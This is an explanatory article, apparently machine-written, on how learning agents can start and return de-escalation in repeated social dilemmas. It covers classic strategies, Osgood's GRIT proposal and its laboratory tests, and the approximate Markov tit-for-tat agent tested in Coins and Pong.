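# Learning agents that initiate and reciprocate de-escalation

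## Repeated games and learning agents

De-escalation occurs when two parties who have been harming each other stop doing so. Starting is usually the hard part, because one side has to stop first and the other may accept the concession without reciprocating. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if the barriers were removed, but a country that removed its own barriers alone would hurt its own economy, so both keep them.

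Artificial agents can get stuck in the same way. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) expected learning agents to meet each other, and people, in settings that mix shared and opposed interests. They thought the outcome would be disastrous if the agents never learned to reciprocate. Researchers have since tried to build agents that can end a run of mutual punishment, at first ones that learn from rewards and more recently ones that run on language models. Their experiments use a small set of games and strategies, most of them from older game theory.

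### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from about 1950, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs that Axelrod used have become the usual ones (the row player's points come first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

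Defection scores higher whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition lets each player reward and punish the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, and each round is followed by another with probability δ, the discount factor. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. The discount factor can also represent the weight a player puts on the next round's points compared with this round's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, the choice between these interpretations makes little mathematical difference.

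If the partner always copies the player's last move, a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). This leaves the player worse off when 3δ > 2, or δ > 2/3. A player who defects for good also gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round, and is worse off when δ > 1/2. So when δ is above 2/3, no pattern of defection against a copying partner benefits the player. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives the corresponding condition for any set of payoffs.

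The argument that repetition supports cooperation requires a game with no known last round. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since they can't punish a defection afterward. What they do in the last round then doesn't depend on the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In long games of fixed length, people behave like this only in the final few rounds, which suggests that this reasoning assumes players are more certain of each other's rationality than real players are.

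Even when the game is open-ended, cooperation is only one possible outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. By the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least the payoff of mutual defection. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so two agents in a feud may both be responding sensibly to each other, and more careful calculation by either of them will not necessarily end it.

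### Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments in which Axelrod invited programs to play the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat was the shortest program in the first tournament and had the highest average score. It won the second too, although all the entrants knew the earlier results. Hilbe and colleagues point out that it won the first tournament without outscoring any single opponent. It did well because its partners ended up cooperating.

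Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties, which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) later adopted as design goals for a learning agent in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Tit-for-tat is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. It is provokable, because it retaliates immediately after a defection. It is forgiving, because one cooperative move from the partner is enough to restore cooperation in the next round. It is also simple, so a partner can work out how it behaves and adapt. The importance of being provokable surprised Axelrod, who had believed that one should be slow to anger. In the tournaments, a player that retaliated slowly risked giving the other player the impression that defecting was worthwhile.

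Tit-for-tat's reputation has since declined somewhat. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and found that the result depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. In the closest replication among the anniversary tournaments of 2004 and 2005, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The four properties have held up better as a description of what one wants from a cooperative agent than as a strategy for winning.

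A grim trigger player is harsher, cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting forever. The threat works at a lower discount factor than tit-for-tat's (1/2 instead of 2/3 with the standard payoffs) because the partner loses every later round of cooperation after even a single defection. But a feud with a grim player can never end, even if the partner goes back to cooperating.

Win-stay lose-shift players start by cooperating, then repeat their last move if it earned 3 or 5 and switch if it earned 0 or 1. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated evolving populations of strategies and found that this rule did unexpectedly well. It corrects occasional mistakes and exploits partners who always cooperate.

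Six rounds against two scripted partners bring out the differences (C for cooperation, D for defection):

| Partner's moves | Strategy | Strategy's moves | Strategy's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C D C C C | Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 17 | 17 |
| C C D C C C | Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 21 | 11 |
| C C D C C C | Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D D D | 21 | 11 |
| C C D D C C | Tit-for-tat | C C C D D C | 15 | 15 |
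| C C D D C C | Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 17 | 12 |
| C C D D C C | Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D C C | 13 | 18 |

If a partner defects once and then returns to cooperation, win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting, as grim trigger does, because its defection in round 4 earns 5 points. If the partner defects twice, both players earn 1 in round 4, and win-stay lose-shift cooperates in the next round, one round earlier than tit-for-tat.

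The strategies also differ in whether they can end mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players who are both defecting will copy each other's defections for the rest of the game, and two grim players will also keep defecting. Two win-stay lose-shift players each earn 1, treat it as a loss, and switch to cooperation together in the next round. But the same rule makes them exploitable. Against a partner who always defects, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates every second round, so the partner earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, and because the 5 comes first, constant defection is the better choice at any discount factor below 1.

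A player who wants to end a feud can also make a conciliatory move, that is, cooperate while the partner is still defecting. Because moves are simultaneous, the partner can only respond in the following round, so the initiator must cooperate for two rounds to avoid answering the partner's cooperation with a new defection. Against a constant defector, the initiator loses 1 point in each of the two rounds, or 1.9 points in total at δ = 0.9. Against a tit-for-tat partner, it loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in every later one, for a net discounted gain of 17. If the partner must be one or the other, the attempt is worth making when the chance of tit-for-tat is at least a little over one in ten.

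Those odds are favorable, but the calculation assumes that the partner's strategy is fixed. A partner that learns from its rewards has just received 5 points for defecting, which reinforces defection.

### Learning from rewards

Tit-for-tat and its relatives are hand-written rules, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns its rule by trial and error. This rule, called a policy, determines how the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action, and in all but the smallest games a neural network computes those probabilities.

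A policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be very small. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a memory of one round, so five probabilities of cooperating fully describe an agent, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With the agent's own move written first and the outcomes in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, the last four probabilities are (1, 0, 1, 0) for tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 0, 0) for a one-round version of grim trigger, and (1, 0, 0, 1) for win-stay lose-shift. Training can move each probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Lerer and Peysakhovich stress that agents need some memory, because an agent with no information about its partner's past behaviour cannot reward or punish it.

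The value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a given state if both players follow given policies. The Q function gives the expected total if the agent first takes a particular action and both players follow their policies after that. If an agent always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner and δ = 0.9, the value of its position is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The Q value of defecting now and cooperating ever after is 29.3, the sum of 5 now, 0 in the next round, and 0.81 × 30 from the round after that onward. A single defection therefore lowers the agent's expected total by 0.7 points.

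Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. Agent 1's policy has parameters θ₁, its partner's has parameters θ₂, and agent 1's expected total reward is V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Each step moves θ₁ slightly in the direction that increases V₁ fastest. Agents can rarely calculate this direction exactly, so they estimate it from a batch of games. In effect, the update makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. An agent that does only this and treats θ₂ as fixed is a naive learner.

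In self-play, agents train against each other or against copies of themselves. This has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, but in social dilemmas, pairs of naive learners mostly end up in mutual defection.

### Markov games and Coins

Few real conflicts limit each side to one cooperative action and one defecting action. A Markov game is a more general model, with a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a separate reward for each player, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game if the state is the pair of moves from the previous round.

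The standard example is Coins, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced. Two players, red and blue, move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board. When the board is empty, a coin of random colour appears on a random square with probability 0.1 at each step. A player picks up a coin by moving onto it and earns 1 point whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. During training, each game ends with a small probability at every step and lasts 500 steps on average. Foerster and colleagues used a variant in which a new coin appears as soon as a player takes the previous one.

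On average, two of every four coins are red and two are blue. If both players take only their own colour, each earns 2 points. If both take any coin they can reach, each still picks up two coins but loses 2 points when the other takes one of its colour, ending with 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich measured the payoffs with trained agents, averaging over 1,000 games for each pairing. Two cooperative agents scored 68 each, and two selfish agents scored 2 each. When a selfish agent met a cooperative one, the selfish agent scored 109 and the cooperative one lost 56. These payoffs rank in the same order as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

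Coins also spreads cooperation and defection over many steps. A red player walking towards a blue coin may be about to take it, or may just be crossing the board. Its partner has to interpret the movement before it can reciprocate.

### Changes within a game and changes through training

An agent can change its behaviour on two timescales. Within a game, its moves can change while its policy stays fixed, as when a tit-for-tat player stops defecting because its partner has cooperated. Training changes the policy itself, for instance when an agent that used to defect after every outcome learns to cooperate after mutual cooperation. In their policy gradient experiments, Foerster and colleagues have agents play a batch of games with fixed policies and update the policies only between games. They compare this to a company that collects data from its fleet of self-driving cars and periodically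 uses it to train and deploy a new policy.

A conciliatory move can work in two ways. It may trigger a cooperative response that is already part of the partner's policy, and this happens within a round or two. Or it may change what the partner finds rewarding, which shifts the partner's policy towards cooperation over many games. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their agent for a single game with a stranger, so it has to succeed in the first way. Foerster and colleagues studied the second way, which requires a partner that is still learning and enough games for its policy to change.

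A language model that plays a repeated game usually has the record of earlier rounds in its input. It can work out from that record what its partner is doing and play differently in round ten than in round two. This in-context learning happens within the game and does not change the model's weights, but to the partner it may look much like a change of policy.

### The abilities that de-escalation requires

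An agent needs several abilities to end a feud, and no classic strategy has them all. It must be able to resume cooperation first, which tit-for-tat and grim trigger never do once both players are defecting. Announcing the move also helps, because a single cooperative act in a run of defections looks much like a mistake. Announcement was central to GRIT, the psychologist Charles Osgood's proposal for reducing tension through small unilateral concessions, but the basic prisoner's dilemma gives players no way to announce anything.

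The initiator must then detect whether its partner has reciprocated, which is trivial when moves are labeled and much harder in Coins. It must also limit how much it gives to a partner who takes the concession and returns nothing, which win-stay lose-shift fails to do. Finally, it must recover from retaliation, including accidental retaliation. When moves occasionally go wrong, a single error can lead two tit-for-tat players to punish each other for a long time.

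## Osgood's proposal for reducing tension and its laboratory tests

Osgood, who taught at the University of Illinois, developed GRIT during the Cold War as a way out of the nuclear arms race. He set it out in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) and at book length in *An alternative to war or surrender* (1962). He thought of the acronym while doodling at a conference and liked it because the method would take determination.

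Osgood described an arms race as a series of steps taken without negotiation, in which each side responds to the other's new weapons by adding its own. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he argued that the same process could lower tension if the steps were conciliatory. One side would make a small concession, the other would respond in kind, and both could then make slightly larger ones. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes him calling this "an arms race in reverse". He had already made the argument in a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought each superpower might respond to peaceful moves because it reacted so readily to the other's threats.

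Osgood expected each side to distrust the other's concessions. He argued that people in a conflict assume their own side is good and the other is bad, so they judge the same act differently depending on who does it. In the 1960s, for example, many Americans suspected that the split between Russia and China was a Communist trick. Osgood also thought that people under stress fall back on habit when they most need new ideas. Many of his rules therefore aim to make a concession hard to misread.

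### The ten rules in a repeated game

The basic prisoner's dilemma has no small concessions. One way to add them is to split each round into ten issues, each a prisoner's dilemma worth a tenth of the standard payoffs. If the players can also send messages between rounds, the ten rules that Osgood gave in 1983 translate roughly as follows:

| | Osgood's rule | In the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the capacity for nuclear retaliation | Keep the option of defecting on every issue |
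| 2 | Keep the capacity for a graded response to conventional attack | If the partner goes back to defecting on an issue, defect on it too |
| 3 | Adjust the risk to how much the opponent reciprocates | Cooperate on more issues if the partner does, and otherwise keep the concession the same size |
| 4 | Vary the area and the place | Spread the concessions over different issues |
| 5 | Show a sincere intent to reduce tension | Declare the change of strategy at the start and don't mix in threats |
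| 6 | Announce each step in advance as part of a policy | Name the issue before cooperating on it |
| 7 | Invite reciprocation in some form | Ask for cooperation, but let the partner choose the issue |
| 8 | Carry out announced steps on schedule | Cooperate as announced, whatever the partner has or hasn't promised |
| 9 | Continue for a considerable period, even without reciprocation | Repeat the small concession for many rounds |
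| 10 | Make steps unambiguous and verifiable | Start with issues on which the partner can see the move clearly |

Rules 2 and 9 are compatible because they apply to different responses. If the partner does nothing, the initiator patiently continues, but if the partner attacks, the initiator retaliates in proportion. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood's 1980 criteria put much more emphasis than his earlier ones on protecting the initiator from defection. The 1983 list omits a 1962 rule that the opponent must be unable to predict an initiative's area, place or timing before it is announced.

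Osgood justified rule 5 psychologically, arguing that threats and promises call up incompatible reactions, so mixing them makes both less believable. Rule 4 keeps the initiator from becoming weak in any one area and from pressing the opponent repeatedly in the same place, which would limit the opponent's options for responding. Under rule 7, the initiator avoids specifying exactly what it wants in return, because a precise request sounds like a demand and implies retaliation if the other side refuses. Osgood believed that reciprocating voluntarily changed an opponent's attitude more than anything the initiator could do. *ALSO* (2026) includes the same advice, to invite reciprocation without demanding it, in a sample instruction for language-model agents.

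Rule 8 is the most demanding. An initiator that waits for a promise before acting is bargaining, and one that withdraws a step after announcing it shows that its announcements are unreliable. As a safeguard, Osgood proposed that the initiator should decide, before announcing a step, that it can accept taking that step and getting nothing back.

### Tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and negotiated agreements

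In the ten-issue game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates on exactly the issues on which its partner cooperated in the last round. A simple GRIT player cooperates on those issues plus one more. This version is cautious, since Osgood would let the steps themselves grow, but some learning methods that raise cooperation gradually use a similar small margin. The table shows six rounds that follow a period of mutual defection on all ten issues:

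| Partner | Strategy | Issues on which it cooperates | Strategy's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | GRIT | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperation | 10 in every round | 15 | 20 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always defects | GRIT | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
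| Always defects | Unconditional cooperation | 10 in every round | 0 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat is safe here but does not end the feud. Unconditional cooperation ends it immediately if the partner is willing to cooperate, but gives the partner no reason to, because a partner that keeps defecting earns 5 points a round instead of 3. GRIT does give the partner a reason. At δ = 0.9, a partner that reciprocates issue by issue gains about 10 discounted points over continued mutual defection, compared with 4 for one that takes the single concession forever and returns nothing.

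However, caution reduces the initiator's gain. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the GRIT player gains about 7.9 discounted points over continued mutual defection, less than half of the 17 it would gain by cooperating on everything at once. Against a constant defector, it loses 1 point in total if it never gives up. GRIT is therefore worth trying only if the chance that the partner will reciprocate is at least about one in nine, slightly higher than for a full-sized attempt abandoned after two rounds. If the player also abandoned GRIT after two unanswered rounds, a chance of about one in forty would be enough.

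Small steps limit the loss from an attempt at de-escalation, but repeating them adds back most of the loss they avoid. Persistence makes sense if partners are slow to respond, as Osgood expected them to be. He compared the effect of repeated initiatives to pounding on a nail.

In a negotiated agreement, the parties commit themselves first and act afterwards. This works badly when each side is waiting for the other to concede. Under GRIT, one side acts without any commitment from the other, and the two then take turns leading and following. In the 1962 book, Osgood described the process as "more like courtship than marriage". He had the same goals as disarmament negotiators and thought initiatives might give negotiations the momentum they lacked.

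People also confused GRIT with unilateral disarmament. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished the two in *Unilateral Initiatives*. Unilateral disarmers would quickly dismantle their country's military, or at least its nuclear weapons, whatever the opponent did. Someone taking unilateral initiatives moves in limited steps, each small enough for the other side to reciprocate.

### The risk of looking weak

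Many people's first objection to GRIT is that a rival will read a concession as weakness and push harder. Osgood shared this concern about large concessions, writing that an opponent might see a sudden, sweeping first move as a lack of confidence and become more aggressive. He therefore wanted a country to start with small steps and keep its means of retaliation, so that a rival who misread a concession could do only limited damage. He conceded that GRIT was risky, but said that staying in a tense standoff was risky too, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages".

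That answers the worry about losses better than the worry about misreading. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn summarises Osgood as asking for steps small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. It is hard to meet both requirements at once. A concession worth a tenth of a point is safe because the player gives up so little, but a player with no peaceful intentions could make it for the same reason. The player therefore has to rely heavily on the announcements and the long run of kept promises to convince the adversary.

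Small steps also protect the initiator less as the process succeeds. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who was trustworthy on minor issues will stay so when the stakes rise. In the ten-issue game, a partner that stops cooperating on one issue gains 0.2 points in that round, and the initiator loses 0.3. If the two are cooperating on all ten issues and the partner stops on all of them, it gains 2 and the initiator loses 3. By then, only the prospect of retaliation and the value of future cooperation deter the partner, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

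Horowitz made a more fundamental objection, that the strategy assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union would be willing and able to follow an American lead. Officials under stress behave irrationally, and some groups, such as workers in arms factories, depended on the Cold War for their livelihoods. In game terms, he was questioning whether the two sides were in a prisoner's dilemma. If a government gains more from hostility than from mutual restraint, a series of small concessions will not make cooperation its better choice.

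### The 1963 thaw

Osgood's main real-world example was the summer of 1963. On June 10, President Kennedy announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. Five days later, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the decision and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon agreed on a hotline and then on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Bunn also lists reciprocal cuts to defence budgets, the production of fissile material for weapons, and front-line troops in Central Europe.

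The pattern fits GRIT well, but it is less clear that Kennedy was following it. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood points to two entries for the book in Kennedy's papers, one of them for a copy sent by someone in Ann Arbor. But the Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not hear of GRIT until long afterwards and said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened both governments the previous autumn, so they might have eased tensions without such a strategy.

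The thaw stalled within months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whom the Quarterly quotes, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approach of an American election year. He also described a danger that Washington had apparently not anticipated. Once the Soviet government began to offer its own initiatives, Washington had to respond or damage the new mood. A government that starts a GRIT exchange therefore gives up some control over what comes later.

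### Experiments with people

A single historical episode can't show what would have happened without the concessions, so psychologists tested the idea in the laboratory. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran several experiments in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent they believed was another person, but whose moves followed a script.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each against one of four scripted strategies:

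- The GRIT player made a general statement of intent, announced specific choices, and retaliated to some extent if the participants exploited it.
- A competitive player also made announcements but used them to deceive.
- A tit-for-tat player sent no messages.
- A control player cooperated half the time.

GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other three, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups was notable because earlier research had found that groups try to influence others in less conciliatory ways than individuals do, and are sometimes less cooperative.

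In the final ten rounds, all four scripts switched to steady cooperation without announcements, and the differences between the conditions, including GRIT's advantage, disappeared towards the end of that block. GRIT may mainly speed up cooperation, since people who had faced a deceiver or an erratic player eventually responded to consistent cooperation too. That is still valuable in a feud, where every round of delay harms both sides. But the result is not evidence that a GRIT opening makes cooperation more durable once the partner's behaviour is the same.

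The comparison with tit-for-tat is also hard to interpret because only the GRIT player could send messages, and the messages alone might account for the gap. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, came closer to isolating the effect of what the initiator says. They had 24 women and 24 men play 30 rounds against a simulated partner that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round 10, some participants received a handwritten note saying, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note saying that the partner would cooperate, because that was how both could get the most points. The rest received no note.

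Both notes increased cooperation, and the unconditional one increased it more. The gap was largest in the last ten rounds, when the partner cooperated every time and was easiest to exploit. This is evidence against the idea that people simply take advantage of an unconditional offer. When both players move at once, neither can check that the other has cooperated before choosing, so "If you cooperate, I will" leaves unclear who will take the risk first, whereas the unconditional note makes this clear. However, the unconditional note also gave a reason for cooperating, which the conditional one did not, so some of its effect may have come from the appeal to shared interest.

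These experiments have limits that matter for artificial agents. The initiator was always a script, with nothing to lose and no incentive to give up, so the results show how people respond to GRIT but provide little evidence about whether a player whose own points were at stake would start it and stick with it. Participants played for points over 30 rounds, which is very different from a conflict in which one mistaken concession could be disastrous. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) used a larger sample of 96 people, but again with a simulated partner and three blocks of ten rounds.

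The 1979 and 1981 experiments also started from a milder conflict than a real feud. The simulated player cooperated half the time before it turned conciliatory, so participants had faced an unreliable partner rather than a consistently hostile one. People who have just been through a long run of mutual punishment may be slower to believe an announcement.

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between nations. Both the laboratory and the international studies found that general reciprocity usually wins an adversary's cooperation if the player also uses unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. A player would make conciliatory moves to get out of a deadlock, and could then rely on something close to tit-for-tat. This is a narrower use of conciliatory moves than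 Osgood had in mind.

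## Recognising defection and returning to cooperation: approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Participants in Lindskold's experiments could see whether their partner had cooperated, because the game gave them two labelled choices. Moves in richer games such as Coins have no such labels, so a tit-for-tat player would have no clear choice to copy.

In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an agent that can train on a Markov game for as long as it needs and then plays it once with an unfamiliar partner. During that game, it must detect defection, punish it and return to cooperation, which it does by switching between two policies it learned in training.

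### Two policies from two kinds of training

Ordinary self-play tends to end in mutual defection, even when conditions favour cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents that could remember the previous round, and they started each game as if both players had just cooperated. The agents still learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers cut the reward for defecting so far that cooperating earned a higher reward even in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

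amTFT therefore gets its cooperative policy from a change in the rewards. In one training run, two agents play each other and both receive the sum of the two players' rewards. Taking a coin of the other player's colour then costs each of them 1 point (1 gained minus 2 lost), so they learn to leave it. In a second run, each agent receives only its own reward, and both learn to take every coin they can reach.

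The cooperative run is mathematically easier because both agents pursue the same total reward. This amounts to one learner controlling two players, so the usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning apply. Selfish self-play has no such guarantee, and the researchers assumed that it would converge. They also defined cooperation as maximising total reward, which is natural in a symmetric game like Coins but disputable when most of the gains can go to one player.

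### Measuring what the partner gained

An amTFT agent judges a move by how much the partner gained from it. At each step, it calculates a debit:

debit = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, c)

Here s is the current state, a is the partner's actual move, and c is the move the agent's cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. Q₂ is the partner's Q function, assuming both players cooperate after the given move.

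The agent estimates the debit by simulated play. If a and c are the same move, the debit is zero. Otherwise, the agent simulates two equally large batches of games, one starting with a and the other with c. After the first move, both players follow the cooperative policies for a fixed number of steps. The debit is the difference between the partner's average totals in the two batches.

Suppose a red player steps onto a blue coin. It gains a point that a cooperative player would have passed up, and it can expect about the same score afterwards, so the debit is about 1. If it only walks towards the blue coin, the debit is close to zero, because the simulated player cooperates from that position and turns away. The debit is also zero if the red player takes a different route of the same length to a red coin. The agent therefore doesn't have to guess intentions from movement, but it reacts only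 after the coin has been taken.

Simulation takes a lot of computation during the game. A neural network that predicted Q₂ directly would be faster, but any bias in its predictions adds up over hundreds of steps. Cooperative players never take each other's coins, so their games provide no examples of the defections the network most needs to evaluate. Lerer and Peysakhovich got such a network to work in Coins by training it on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play, though simulation still gave better results.

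The debit counts the partner's gain and leaves out the agent's loss. This works for a selfish partner, which will stop defecting if it loses more from punishment than it gained by defecting. A spiteful partner that harmed the agent without gaining anything would add nothing to the debit.

### How long to punish

The agent adds the debits to a running total, W. It keeps cooperating while W is below a threshold T, which leaves room for errors in the estimates. Once W passes T, the agent looks for a number of rounds k such that

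V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both defect for k rounds, then cooperate) > α × W

V₂ is the partner's value function. The constant α is greater than 1, so the partner must lose more than it gained. The agent then follows its selfish policy for k rounds, resets W to zero and returns to its cooperative policy, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

With the standard payoffs, no discounting and T = 0, a partner that defects on a cooperating agent gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection (1 instead of 3). If α = 1.5, the partner's loss has to exceed 3 points, so k = 2. A permanent defector then earns 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, an average of 7/3 a round, which is less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. The agent earns 0, 1, 1 in each cycle, an average of 2/3 a round.

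With only one round of punishment, a permanent defector would earn 5 and 1 alternately and average 3, the same as for cooperating. One round is enough for tit-for-tat because a partner that wants to restore cooperation has to cooperate while tit-for-tat is still defecting, and gets 0 for that round. An amTFT agent doesn't require this, so it has to punish for longer.

Tit-for-tat needs a higher discount factor δ than grim trigger because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, it punishes for only one round. Similarly, amTFT needs a higher δ when its punishments are shorter. A punishment of k rounds outweighs a single defection if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is greater than 1. This is impossible for k = 1. It requires a δ above about 0.62 for k = 2 and above about 0.54 for k = 3, and the threshold falls towards 1/2 as k grows.

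Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, in a version with exact values and T = 0, the partner's best choice is to cooperate, provided that three conditions hold:

- Cooperative policies are interchangeable. Any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and every such pair divides the total in the same way.
- While the agent is punishing, the selfish policy is the partner's best response, however long the punishment lasts.
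- In every state, V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both defect) > d*/δ, where d* is the most that the partner could ever gain from a single deviation.

A partner that knows exactly how the agent works then earns the most by cooperating when the agent is cooperating and defecting when the agent is punishing. If nothing goes wrong, two players who start by cooperating keep cooperating, and a game that starts in a punishment phase eventually returns to cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the third condition becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 1/2.

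The proof uses a standard result that a policy is optimal if no single deviation from it increases the payoff. During punishment, the second condition rules out a profitable deviation. During cooperation, a deviation gains at most d*, which must be weighed against a punishment that starts one step later. If the agent defecting forever would reduce the partner's payoff by more than d*/δ, then defecting for some finite number of rounds would too, and the agent can use that number as k.

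A stranger doesn't have the knowledge that the theorem assumes. It has to learn from experience that defection leads to punishment and that the punishment will end, so the theorem doesn't show how real partners will respond.

### Tests in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in a modified version of the Atari game Pong, in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Scoring is therefore a defection, and the best joint result is a rally that never ends. The Pong agents learned from screen pixels. Those trained to cooperate hit the ball gently back and forth, while those trained selfishly tried to score.

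The researchers compared amTFT with the two policies it is built from and with a version of grim trigger, which switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as the partner made a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made. They used three measures:

- Self-match is a strategy's score against a copy of itself.
- Safety is its score against a selfish agent, minus what a selfish agent scores against another selfish agent. A large negative number means that the strategy is easy to exploit.
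- Incentive is what a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy, minus what the partner earns by being selfish. A positive number means that cooperation pays.

| Game | Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Coins | Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Coins | Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
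| Pong | Always cooperative | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Pong | Always selfish | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Pong | amTFT | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Pong | Grim trigger | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, two amTFT agents playing together did almost as well as two unconditional cooperators. amTFT was also the only strategy against which a partner earned more by cooperating (65 points) than by being selfish (32 points). Against a selfish agent, it lost a little over a quarter as much as the unconditional cooperator did, which is similar to the one third in the worked example.

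Grim trigger failed because separately trained cooperative agents don't move in the same way. Two of them may take different routes to the same coin, and the first harmless difference set off permanent punishment. As a result, grim trigger behaved almost exactly like the selfish policy, even towards partners who had not defected. In Coins, it exploited unconditional cooperators as fully as a selfish agent did.

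The evidence from Pong is weaker. The results for each pairing in the paper's appendix imply that amTFT has a safety of about −4, not −1, and an incentive of about zero. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, tested the same 18 pairs of trained agents and found a safety of −5.2 and an incentive of 2.6. amTFT clearly limits its losses in Pong, but it gives the partner only a slight reason to cooperate.

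These opponents followed fixed policies, so they couldn't search for weaknesses. In another experiment with Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new, selfish learners against partners with fixed strategies. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to take every coin. Those paired with the selfish policy also learned to do this, but slowly, because the trained opponent reached coins so quickly that a beginner could rarely pick any up. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players did better than two selfish agents.

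This is good evidence that a learner can discover the incentive, at least in Coins. The researchers also tried the experiment in Pong, but the training algorithm was unstable at the discount rate needed for the threat of punishment to work. The learners in Coins were beginners, and they met an agent that opened every game by cooperating. It may be harder to win over a partner that has already learned to defect and is in the middle of a feud.

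### The return as a conciliatory move

An amTFT agent resumes cooperation after k rounds of punishment even if its partner has defected throughout, whereas a tit-for-tat or grim trigger player would keep defecting. The agent therefore makes a conciliatory move after every punishment.

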